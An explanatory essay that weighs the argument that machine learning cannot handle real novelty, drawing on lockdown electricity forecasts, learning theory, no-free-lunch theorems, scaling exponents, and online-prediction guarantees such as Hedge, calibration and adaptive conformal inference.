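# The claim that AI will produce no surprises because the world breaks the assumptions of prediction

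## The claim and the terms it uses

Most current artificial intelligence rests on machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a program until it reproduces the patterns in a large body of past examples. Some philosophers and complexity scientists (researchers who study systems of many interacting parts, such as ecosystems and economies) argue that this method has a built-in limit, because past patterns help only in a world that stays stable and has a fixed list of possibilities. They say the real world has neither property, and conclude that AI cannot capture anything truly new. Some machine-learning researchers accept much of this argument but think engineers can fix the problem.

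French electricity demand in the spring of 2020 illustrates the critics' point. The utility Électricité de France forecasts demand from the calendar, the temperature and recent consumption. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) fitted a model of this kind to data from January 2012 to August 2019. From September to mid-March, its forecasts missed by 1.39% on average. France then went into lockdown, which had no counterpart in the nearly eight years of data, and the average error over the next month was 4.83%. The model kept predicting too much demand because it had learned the pattern of an ordinary Tuesday, for example, while demand on a Tuesday in lockdown looked like a Saturday's.

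The same researchers also tried to repair the model by letting some of its coefficients change with each new observation. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as data come in. This reduced the first month's error to 2.73%. A weighted mix of a dozen forecasts did slightly better, at 2.54%, and its error fell to 1.49% between mid-April and early June, which is close to normal. But people supplied part of the insight. The researchers told the filter when the break had happened, and without that information its error for the first month was 3.66%. They also added to the mix a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday.

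So the fixed model failed much as the critics would expect, and the adaptive one recovered within weeks, with human help. The case is mild in one respect, because the right answer was still a number of megawatts and nothing turned up that the model had no way to represent.

### The argument in steps

1. A learning system finds patterns in past data and projects them onto new cases.
2. The projection is reliable only if the process behind the data is stable and the list of things that can happen is fixed.
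3. The world, or at least the part of it that contains organisms, minds and societies, is not stable and has no fixed list.
4. Therefore AI cannot capture real novelty.

This argument is a composite, and its supporters rely on different halves of step 2. One half can fail without the other. For example, the lockdown broke the stability but did not change the list of possible outcomes.

The argument also depends heavily on what "reliable" means. It can mean that a theorem guarantees the result, or that the result is usually right in practice. Losing the guarantee is a much smaller loss than losing the practical success, and step 4 requires the loss of practical success.

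The argument descends from the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In an example from Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread has done so before. Hume asked what justifies this expectation, since any appeal to past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past. His doubt applies to people as much as machines, so anyone who wants a conclusion about machines alone has to add that living things have some other way of dealing with the new.

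### Four conclusions that need different evidence

"Capture novelty" in step 4 is vague, and people draw at least four conclusions from it.

The foresight claim is that AI cannot foresee new events. Testing it means asking a system about events that occur after its training data ends and scoring its answers once the outcomes are known, preferably alongside human forecasters' answers to the same questions.

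The coping claim is that AI cannot act well when something new happens. This is separate from the claim about prediction, because people can turn off the water when a pipe bursts without having predicted it. An example from January 2026 shows that an AI system can also handle an event it did not predict. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the American capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro within hours of the raid. ChatGPT's output denied that it had happened. The training data for that version ended in September 2024. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and gave the right answer. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. ChatGPT had not predicted the raid in either case, and whether it answered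 correctly depended on whether it searched.

Deliberately changing a system's surroundings gives better evidence of how it copes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which were language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks with a known solution and changed something the solution relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only. They did not tell the agent about the change, and they checked that the task was still solvable. All seven models did worse. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and further training on altered tasks narrowed the gap. The drop is large, but the agents still succeeded more than half the time, so it does not show that they cannot cope with change. The novelty was also modest, because read-only folders already exist and were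 new only relative to the agent's plan.

The origination claim is that AI cannot produce anything new. The evidence for or against it is the output itself, such as a proof, a design or a piece of music, judged by some standard of what counts as new. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, grant that nobody can fully predict what present systems will produce. But they deny that the output is "unprestatable", Stuart Kauffman's word for outcomes that no one could have listed beforehand. By that standard, a picture that surprises everyone who sees it may still not count as new.

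The last is the trajectory claim, that AI itself will not develop in surprising ways. The test is to compare what informed people have expected of AI with what they got. None of the main critics states this claim outright. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) come nearest in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they dismiss as hyperbole the idea that hyperintelligent machines will "switch off" mankind. The book they are defending is subtitled *AI without Fear*. The trajectory claim also does not follow from the other three, because a machine that cannot predict anything may still develop in ways that are very hard for people to predict.

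### What the terms mean

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A spam filter, for instance, starts with numbers that are useless for the task. The training procedure runs the filter on old messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce its mistakes.

The training distribution is the probability distribution that those examples are usually assumed to come from. For the spam filter, it gives the probability of each kind of message, such as a newsletter or a fake invoice, appearing in the mail its makers collected. Nobody observes the distribution directly, and the makers have only a sample from it.

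The standard assumption is that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Each example comes from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others, like repeated rolls of one die. Daily weather breaks the assumption, because rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely.

Stationarity is a weaker assumption. A process is stationary if its statistics do not change over time, even if each moment depends on the last. The weather on July days in a single town is close to stationary, as long as the climate doesn't change. Wet days cluster together, but average July rainfall stays about the same over the long run.

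A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. One person who rolls a die six thousand times gets about the same average as six thousand people who roll once each, so die-rolling is ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the economist Ole Peters, in which a gambler tosses a coin every round and the toss multiplies their money by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all possible gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss turns 100 euros into 90, and almost every gambler who keeps playing goes broke.

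Stationarity and ergodicity are easily confused, but they are different properties. Suppose a bag holds one coin with two heads and one with two tails, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is stationary because its probabilities don't change over time. It is not ergodic, because any single run is all heads or all tails, while the average over all possible runs is half heads.

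Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, even if the only difference is how often familiar things happen. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco that switched off traffic lights across the city. The company had designed its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally to request confirmation before proceeding. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars responded late and added to the congestion.

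A closed world is a setting, such as chess, in which every possible outcome, object and action is fixed and listed in advance. A model's possibility space (physicists say phase space) is the set of all states or outcomes it allows. For chess, this space is enormous but never grows. In an open world, new kinds of things and events can appear that nobody listed in advance. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a program that has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap. The program then meets a new species whose measurements fall within the edible range. Eating the mushroom is reasonable if the training examples cover all the possibilities, but a sensible forager would leave it alone if they might not.

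An open world will eventually bring distribution shift, but the shift can also happen without one. During the French lockdown, demand shifted sharply while the possibility space stayed the same.

### Who holds the view, and how far each goes

Landgrebe and Smith go furthest, arguing in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches general human intelligence, will never be possible. They argue that brains and societies are complex systems, which evolve, are driven, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states, and that no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.

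The position is less sweeping in other ways. Its proponents are materialists and do not appeal to anything non-physical in the mind. They call language models very effective in software engineering, provided people carefully review the output. They concede that flaws in today's AI benchmarks do not prove their thesis. They also make a falsifiable prediction that machines will fail to handle sequences of text absent from their training data on continually renewed tests built from held-out material.

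William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects to the word "impossible". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he argues that the book establishes a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. The objection seems right, because Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that their case rests on the models being unobtainable, and what people can obtain may change. But the objection leaves open whether they are right about current techniques.

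Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and his co-authors question whether all possibilities can be listed in advance. Their central concept is the affordance, a use or opportunity that an object or situation offers to an agent with goals. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it also opens paint cans, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows, and nobody can list all its uses beforehand. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) conclude that algorithms cannot find or exploit new affordances because they work from a predefined set of objects and properties. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which Jaeger co-wrote in 2024, similarly distinguishes the "large world" of organisms from the "small world" of algorithms, where every problem is already well defined.

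Their conclusion covers not just machine learning but every program that a standard computer can run, and robots too. They allow that powerful AI with "quite impressive and general abilities" may be possible, and deny only that it would amount to full general intelligence.

Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and their co-authors are machine learning researchers, and they call the problem a blind spot. They argue that the field's mathematics leaves out Knightian uncertainty, where no one can assign well-founded probabilities because some of the outcomes are unknown. (It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.) They want machines that can succeed in unforeseeable situations, or at least fail gracefully, and they write that they are "not skeptics of algorithmic intelligence". *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training AI agents,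 similarly accepts that real environments contain countless scenarios that no one could design by hand and supply as training data. It proposes systems that keep generating new challenges to learn from.

Roli, Lehman and their colleagues agree that living things manage in an open world, but they disagree about where the ability comes from. Roli and colleagues trace it to life itself. They argue that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself going, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. Lehman and colleagues trace it to evolution, which tries many variants without foresight and discards the ones that fail. They think engineers could, in principle, build more of that process into machine learning, and they name artificial life, the attempt to reproduce lifelike evolution in software, as one promising route. Roli and colleagues say that algorithmic attempts to create truly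 open-ended evolution in artificial life are doomed to fail.

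## Why learning from data needs the future to resemble the past

Critics of AI say that projecting past patterns onto new cases is reliable only in a stable world. Machine-learning theory makes this claim precise for the simplest case, where past and future data come from the same fixed distribution. The same mathematics also gives an upper limit on how large the errors can be when the distribution changes.

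### Two kinds of risk

The makers of a spam filter can count its mistakes on messages that people have already labelled. The average is the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the filter, xᵢ is a message, yᵢ is its correct label and n is the number of messages. The loss ℓ is 1 when the filter is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the empirical risk is just the share of mistakes. What the makers really want is the true risk, the chance that the filter gets the next message wrong:

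R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from the distribution D

E is the expected value. The fixed distribution is needed here, as Landgrebe and Smith point out. The first formula is only a count, and it is good evidence about the true risk only if the labelled messages come from the same D as future ones.

If they did, the evidence is strong. Suppose the filter gets 500 messages wrong out of 10,000 that its makers held back from training, an error of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how far such a count is likely to stray from the truth:

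P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

If the right-hand side is 0.05 and n is 10,000, ε is about 0.014. So with 95% confidence, the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%, or between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The inequality holds whatever spam looks like and however the filter works, but it requires independent draws from one unchanging D and a filter that has not already seen the test. That last condition can fail in practice. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after an audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without searching for them.

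Suppose the mail changes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. If the distance between the old mail and the new is 0.10, no event's probability has risen by more than 10 percentage points. A mistake by the filter is one such event, so the upper limit on its error rate rises from 6.4% to about 16.4%. The error rate rises by the full 10 points only if the change consists entirely of messages the filter gets wrong replacing messages it gets right. A change towards mail the filter handles well would lower the error rate.

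A shift therefore weakens the guarantee in proportion to its size, and only a large shift makes the guarantee worthless. But nobody knows how large a future shift will be, so the 0.10 is an assumption that no amount of old mail can confirm.

### Changes that show and changes that don't

The distribution D over pairs of inputs and answers has two parts: how often each input occurs, and how likely each answer is given that input. Either can change while the other stays the same.

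The inputs change if, say, a filter trained on English mail starts to receive Portuguese mail. Its makers can detect this without new labels by comparing the new messages with the old ones. They could train a second program to tell the two apart, and if it does better than chance, the inputs have changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the filter now makes more mistakes, since it may work just as well on Portuguese.

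The relation between inputs and answers changes if the same message should now get a different label. For example, subscribers who used to welcome a shop's newsletter might tire of it and start marking it as spam. The newsletter looks the same, so nobody can discover the change from the incoming mail without new labels.

The French lockdown was largely a change of this second sort, since the calendar and the weather looked normal and only the demand was unusual. The forecasters at least got their labels quickly, because the grid's meters recorded the true demand. A bank may have to wait years to learn whether its borrowers will repay.

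### No free lunch

All of this assumes there is a pattern to learn. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seem to put even that in doubt, and some philosophers read them as a radical version of Hume's problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to explain them.

On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories. A person who always guesses "tasty" makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in the last. Any other rule gets the same tally, though its mistakes fall in different histories, and this holds even for a perverse rule such as always betting that a run of good breakfasts will end. If all eight histories are equally likely,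 every rule is wrong half the time on average.

The result depends entirely on the assumption that all histories are equally likely. After two tasty breakfasts, two histories remain possible, one in which the third breakfast is tasty and one in which it isn't. If both are equally likely, the first two mornings give no information about the third. The same would be true after a thousand mornings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that no algorithm learns.

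Wolpert answered that the user of an algorithm has to justify any weighting other than an equal one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting is itself a strong claim about the world, and that Wolpert never justified it. Their argument seems stronger. Wolpert himself wrote that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

A weaker theorem holds without the equal weighting. For any fixed rule that turns data into conclusions, there is some situation where it does badly and another rule does well. So no learner is universal, and each one has a built-in bias towards certain patterns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this doesn't undermine machine learning, because many standard algorithms have the user supply the bias openly, by choosing a family of candidate patterns such as straight lines. The theory then guarantees that the algorithm will do about as well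 as that family allows. They also note that the theorems cover only fixed rules, and they leave open whether everyday human reasoning follows one. The critics can therefore use the weaker theorem to distinguish people from machines only if they can show that people don't follow such a rule.

Whether all patterns are equally likely in the real world is partly an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) approaches it through compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string of bits has a program even 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in 500,000.

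Real data are far from random. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and data tables, and the labels of most datasets shrank far more than chance could explain. Networks designed to recognise images also learned to predict airline delays and clicks from tables that the researchers had rearranged as pictures. Language models, including untrained ones, assigned higher probability to simpler sequences. Neural networks are therefore biased towards simple solutions, which many real problems tend to have.

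This is a good answer to the claim that all possible worlds count equally, but it answers the critics of AI less well, because every dataset in the experiments came from the past. A sequence can be simple until the day a lockdown begins and then change. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the no-free-lunch problem from a trained model's failure on data unlike its training data.

### When the test itself is invalid

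*No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024), published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a more specific reason for doubt. It finds that a test can be worthless even if the world has structure. The paper concerns data that companies collect passively, by recording whatever people happen to do.

The operators of a film site might want to know how accurately they can predict the rating every user would give every film. They can test their predictions only against the ratings users have given, which are mostly for popular films. The test data therefore come from a different distribution than the full set of user-film pairs. In this example, the true ratings never change and the lists of users and films are complete, so the world is stationary and closed, and only the inputs shift.

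Nickel assumes that the grid is fairly simple, with a low rank k. This means roughly that k independent traits, such as a taste for horror or for long films, account for every rating. Whether a test can work depends on how the known ratings are spread. The k-core is the set of users and films left after repeatedly deleting any that have fewer than k remaining ratings. If any users or films fall outside the k-core, infinitely many grids fit all the known ratings and can differ enormously on the unknown ones.

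The theorem gives all those grids equal weight. The probability that a test score lands within any fixed margin of the true error is then zero, however the score is computed. This includes methods statisticians designed to correct for skewed samples.

Most people rate few items, so the core shrinks fast as the assumed complexity grows. Using numbers that match a well-known set of book ratings, Nickel calculates that tests are valid for all users at rank 8, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. The share also varies by occupation. In MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, a test at rank 60 would be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers.

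Nickel fitted 100 different grids of rank 50 to the same film ratings, and all of them reproduced the known ratings almost perfectly. But for half of the unknown ratings, the largest disagreement between grids was more than 77% of the maximum possible.

The remedy is to deliberately collect the missing ratings that would enlarge the core most. Nickel doubts that one organisation could usually do this and suggests that the people concerned help build the datasets. Passively gathering more data is impractical, because in a typically skewed domain of ten million items, a randomly chosen item would take at least 2 × 10²¹ samples on average to appear once.

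Like Wolpert's, the theorem depends on equal weighting, but only among simple grids that fit the data. Real tastes may well be more orderly than a grid picked at random from that set. The theorem also concerns predictions for every possible pair of user and film. Nickel accepts that tests remain valid for cases like the ones people actually produce. Finally, the theorem is about what anyone can know, so a recommender might predict the unknown ratings very well even if its makers can't prove it.

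### Does more data help?

With a hundred times as many test messages, the spam filter's margin of error would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.14, but the 10 points for the shift would not change. More data from the old source make estimates about the old conditions more precise, but they help with new conditions only if they happen to include examples of them.

Some critics go further and argue that more data can be useless or harmful even when the future resembles the past. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) responds to a 2008 magazine article in which Chris Anderson claimed that huge databases make scientific theories unnecessary. The paper uses Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics which shows that any large enough collection must contain regular patterns, to argue that a big database will contain patterns simply because of its size. For instance, the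 string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal spacing, but adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates such a pattern. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain one, including those produced by tossing a coin.

"The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data" calls a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and argues that most correlations are spurious because most possible databases are random. The chance that a random string of 2,048 bits will compress by 13.6%, which the paper gives as a typical rate for real files, is below 10⁻⁸².

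By the same calculation, if a file of that size does compress by 13.6%, that rules out chance as the explanation. Calude and Longo give all possible databases equal weight, just as the no-free-lunch theorems do with all possible worlds, but the compression experiments show that real data are not typical of all possible databases.

Testing on fresh data also protects against being fooled, because a coincidence in one batch of random data is unlikely to recur in the next. Searching through many patterns raises the risk, but not by much. Suppose someone tries a million patterns on the same 10,000 held-out messages. A standard extension of Hoeffding's inequality, of the kind Goldblum and colleagues use, gives a margin of about 3 percentage points for all million at once, compared with 1.4 for a single pattern.

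Calude and Longo also argue from how long the past takes to repeat itself. In their example, 100 numbered balls start in one urn, and each second a ball chosen at random moves from whichever urn it is in to the other. The original arrangement will return, but on average this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, which is trillions of times the age of the universe. This rules out prediction by finding an exact match in the records. But a learning system doesn't need an exact match. A spam filter, for example, is useful because it can classify messages it has never seen. Calude and Longo conclude only that data mining can enrich the scientific method but not replace it.

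### The "wall" for language models

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, bring this argument to present-day AI and add one about cost. The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. As developers increase the resources N, which can be data, model size or computation, the loss falls roughly as

L = A / N^α

where A is a constant. The exponent α is small, between about 0.05 and 0.1 in the 2020 measurements from OpenAI that they use. If α is 0.1, cutting the loss to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. At 0.05, the figure for computation, it takes 10²⁰ times. Random sampling methods in physics, which have a reputation for slowness, have an exponent of 0.5 and need only 100 times the resources. Coveney and Succi conclude that no affordable amount of scaling will make language models reliable enough for science. They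 attribute the low exponents partly to the flood of spurious correlations.

Strictly speaking, a wall would mean a negative exponent, with more data making predictions worse. We would also expect this if spurious correlations overwhelmed real ones as datasets grew, but it hasn't happened. Coveney and Succi described scaling as "wall-free, for now" in 2025. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) confirmed in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that the exponents had stayed positive as resources grew by several factors of ten.

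The later paper also favours an explanation of the small exponents that doesn't involve spurious correlations. On this account, learning is slow because language varies in so many ways. If the data vary in d independent ways, each example is a point in a d-dimensional cube. We can divide the cube into N small cells of side s, so that N = s⁻ᵈ, and fit a straight-line approximation inside each cell. For a smooth target, the squared error then shrinks as s⁴, which is N^(−4/d). With d around 100, the paper's rough figure for language, the exponent is 0.04.

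The argument about the resources needed for training is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what counts as error. Some text is unpredictable for any reader. For example, no amount of training can reveal which word comes after "my favourite colour is". Critics of the wall argument therefore say that the loss has a floor, and that the loss above it falls much faster, with an exponent of about 1/3.

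Succi and colleagues reply that a floor makes the total loss fall even more slowly, so scaling remains unsustainable. Their own formula shows why the two sides fail to answer each other's arguments. Suppose the floor is a tenth of the initial loss. After a millionfold increase in data, the part above the floor has dropped to 1% of its starting value. Eight times more data would halve that part, but would lower the total only from 10.9% of the initial loss to 10.45%. This slow fall is a real problem if the floor comes from a defect in the method, as Succi and colleagues suspect, but not if the floor consists of unpredictable words, because the model then has very little left to learn.

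The loss is also a poor measure of usefulness. Coveney and Succi grant that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often doesn't matter. They offer OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of diminishing returns, since it cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and brought no substantial gains in mathematics or science. But GPT-4.5 relied on size, and their analysis leaves out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. At most, the exponents show that one way of improving AI is expensive. They don't measure how well a model handles new events, because the text used to measure the loss generally resembles the training text.

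### From no guarantee to certain failure

Landgrebe and Smith write that when the distribution in use differs from the training distribution, even an excellent test score "provides no guarantee as to future performance". This is correct if nothing limits the size of the difference. But they want to conclude that machines will never match general human intelligence, and the risk formulas don't support that conclusion. Even if a good test score means good performance when the distribution stays fixed, it doesn't follow that performance will be bad when the distribution changes.

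After a shift of 0.10, for example, the spam filter's true error could be anywhere from zero to 16.4%, so it could even be lower than the original 5%. The French forecasts also had no valid guarantee during the lockdown, yet the best of them were nearly back to normal accuracy within weeks.

To prove that a system must fail, one must show that the world changes in ways the system handles badly and that the system cannot learn the new pattern in time. Landgrebe and Smith believe their account of complex systems shows this, but that account needs its own evidence. Some guarantees also hold even when the distribution changes, because they come from theorems that compare a predictor with its rivals on whatever data arrive.

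## What can be predicted when no fixed distribution is assumed

Theorems that compare a forecaster with its rivals treat prediction as a game. In each round the forecaster makes a prediction, an opponent decides what happens, and the forecaster learns how large the error was. The opponent can choose events that follow no pattern, or study the forecaster's method and choose events that defeat it. The forecaster can still be sure of doing almost as well as the best of a group of rivals, though not of being right often. The proof assumes nothing about how the events arise.

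### Following the best of ten forecasters

Suppose ten weather services publish a forecast every day, and a farmer doesn't know which to trust. Each service's daily loss is a number from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one. The farmer's regret is the farmer's total loss minus the total loss of the service that turns out to have been best.

The standard way to keep regret low is the exponential-weights algorithm, which researchers also call Hedge:

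1. Give each service a weight of 1.
2. Each day, pick a service at random, with odds in proportion to the weights, and follow its forecast.
3. At the end of the day, multiply each service's weight by e^(−η × loss).
4. Go back to step 2.

The learning rate η controls how quickly forecast errors reduce a service's weight. The usual choice for N services and T days is η = √(8 ln N / T). With 10 services and 10,000 days, η is about 0.043, so a completely wrong forecast reduces a service's weight by about 4%. A service with 100 more such failures than a rival has about 1/73 of the rival's weight.

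Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved a limit on the result, which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives as

regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2)

In the example, this is about 107 extra mistakes over the 10,000 days, or 1.1% of days. If the best service is wrong on 20% of days, the farmer can expect to be wrong on at most about 21.1%, whatever the weather does. Over a million days, the maximum expected gap would shrink to about 0.11% of days.

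The proof is short. The weights add up to N at the start. At the end they add up to at least the best service's own weight, which is e^(−ηL*), where L* is that service's total loss. On a day when the farmer's expected loss is ℓ, the sum of the weights becomes at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was. This step uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality, but the randomness is in the farmer's own pick and not in the weather. Putting the two ends together gives

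regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

and the usual η makes the two terms equal. The weather enters only through the losses, so it can do anything, as long as the opponent doesn't see the day's random pick in advance.

No other algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) rate in the worst case, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018). But the bound is only relative to the best service, so if all ten services are wrong every other day, the farmer will do badly too.

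### When the best forecaster changes

One service might be best in summer and another in winter, so that no single service has a good record over the whole year. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes a tougher standard for such cases. In hindsight, someone divides the record into segments and picks the best service for each. The farmer's regret is the farmer's loss minus the loss of that sequence of services.

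Plain Hedge can do poorly by this standard, because a service that was bad for years has almost no weight left when it becomes good. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth solved the problem in 1995 with an algorithm called fixed share. After each day's update, the farmer scales the weights to add up to 1 and mixes in a small equal share for everyone:

new weight = α/N + (1 − α) × old weight

No weight can then fall below α/N, and a neglected service can recover quickly.

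Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, proved a limit for this method. If m is one more than the number of changes, the regret is at most

√((Tm/2) × (ln N + ln(eT/m)))

For 10 services and 10,000 days, with the Hedge limit in the first row, this gives:

| Changes of best service | Limit on total regret | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 1.1% |
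| 9 | 715 | 7.1% |
| 99 | 1,988 | 19.9% |
| 999 | 5,294 | 52.9% |

With 999 changes, the farmer could be wrong half the time even if the right service was perfect every day. So some stability is still needed, because although the weather can change in any way, which service is best must not change too often. The figures also assume that the farmer set η and α for roughly the right number of changes.

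The weighted mix of forecasts from the French lockdown works on the same principle. The guarantee for such a mix is only as good as the best forecasts in it, and people have to supply those forecasts, as the researchers did with their Saturday forecast.

### Calibration against any weather

Another kind of guarantee, calibration, does not compare the forecaster with rivals. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee this whatever the weather. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many journals rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper circulated as a report in 1991 but was not published until 1998.

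In Hart's own proof, a "rainmaker" decides each day's weather, possibly at random. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could easily calibrate their forecasts by working out the true chance of rain each day and rounding it to the nearest 10%. On days with a 70% forecast, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%, so over many such days the share with rain would be close to that range.

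The forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy but doesn't need to, because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem applies to games in which two players each have a finite number of options and may choose among them at random. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, the forecaster also has one strategy that is good against all of them.

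The random choice is essential. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) recounts an argument that no forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence. A rainmaker who knows the rule can work out each forecast, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so the forecasts don't match how often it rains.

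Calibration can take a long time. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an average error of 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points, and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for an error of one point. The total error over T days then grows at most as T^(2/3), a rate nobody improved on for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) made the first improvement, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent to 0.66294. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no method can get the exponent below 0.54389.

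Even a perfectly calibrated forecast may be of little use. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day for the first half of a period and never in the second half. Someone who forecasts a 100% chance of rain each day in the first half and 0% each day in the second is calibrated, but so is someone who says 50% every day.

### Forecasting by correcting past errors

The minimax proof shows that a calibrated strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced a simple way to construct one in 2005, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains it. The forecaster keeps a running measure of its past errors and chooses each prediction so that this measure can't get much worse, whatever happens next.

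Their simplest example is predicting a basketball player's free throws, with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The score is the gap between the average prediction and the average result. The forecaster first predicts a miss, then keeps a running total of actual hits minus predicted hits, predicting a hit when the total is positive and a miss otherwise. Each prediction after the first therefore repeats the last result, and the predicted number of hits never differs from the true number by more than one.

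Suppose the player alternates between hits and misses, starting with a hit, and the forecaster predicts a miss, then a hit, then a miss, and so on. Every prediction is wrong, but the score is still perfect after any even number of throws.

That score is easy to satisfy, but the same technique also works for stricter ones. It can produce forecasts that are approximately calibrated, and forecasts that do nearly as well as the best of a group of rivals. For yes-or-no events and squared error, its total loss exceeds that of the best of N rivals by at most (ln N)/2. With ten rivals the limit is 1.15, regardless of the number of rounds.

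The defence in the paper's title is therefore limited. Perdomo and Recht argue that once people have decided how to score predictions and what to compare them with, careful bookkeeping is enough to do well. They also insist that nobody can guarantee in advance that the comparison is a good one, and that Hume's problem remains because no algorithm can ensure that the future will look like the past. The farmer knows that the final record will be nearly as good as the best service's, but not that any service will be right tomorrow.

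### Ranges that adjust to a crisis

Banks and engineers often need a range rather than a single number. Conformal prediction finds the size that, say, 90% of a model's past errors stay below, and extends a range that far on either side of the new forecast. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the range contains the true value about 90% of the time. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, but share prices leading into a financial crisis are not.

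Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped this condition by letting the target move. Let α be the share of misses that the user wants, such as 0.1, and α_t the share that the method aims for on day t. After each day the method sets

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. With γ at 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes the next range wider. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

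Whatever process produces the data, the share of misses over T days differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a starting value of 0.1, the limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 days, or about 40 years of trading. After 1,000 days it is 18 points, which is very loose.

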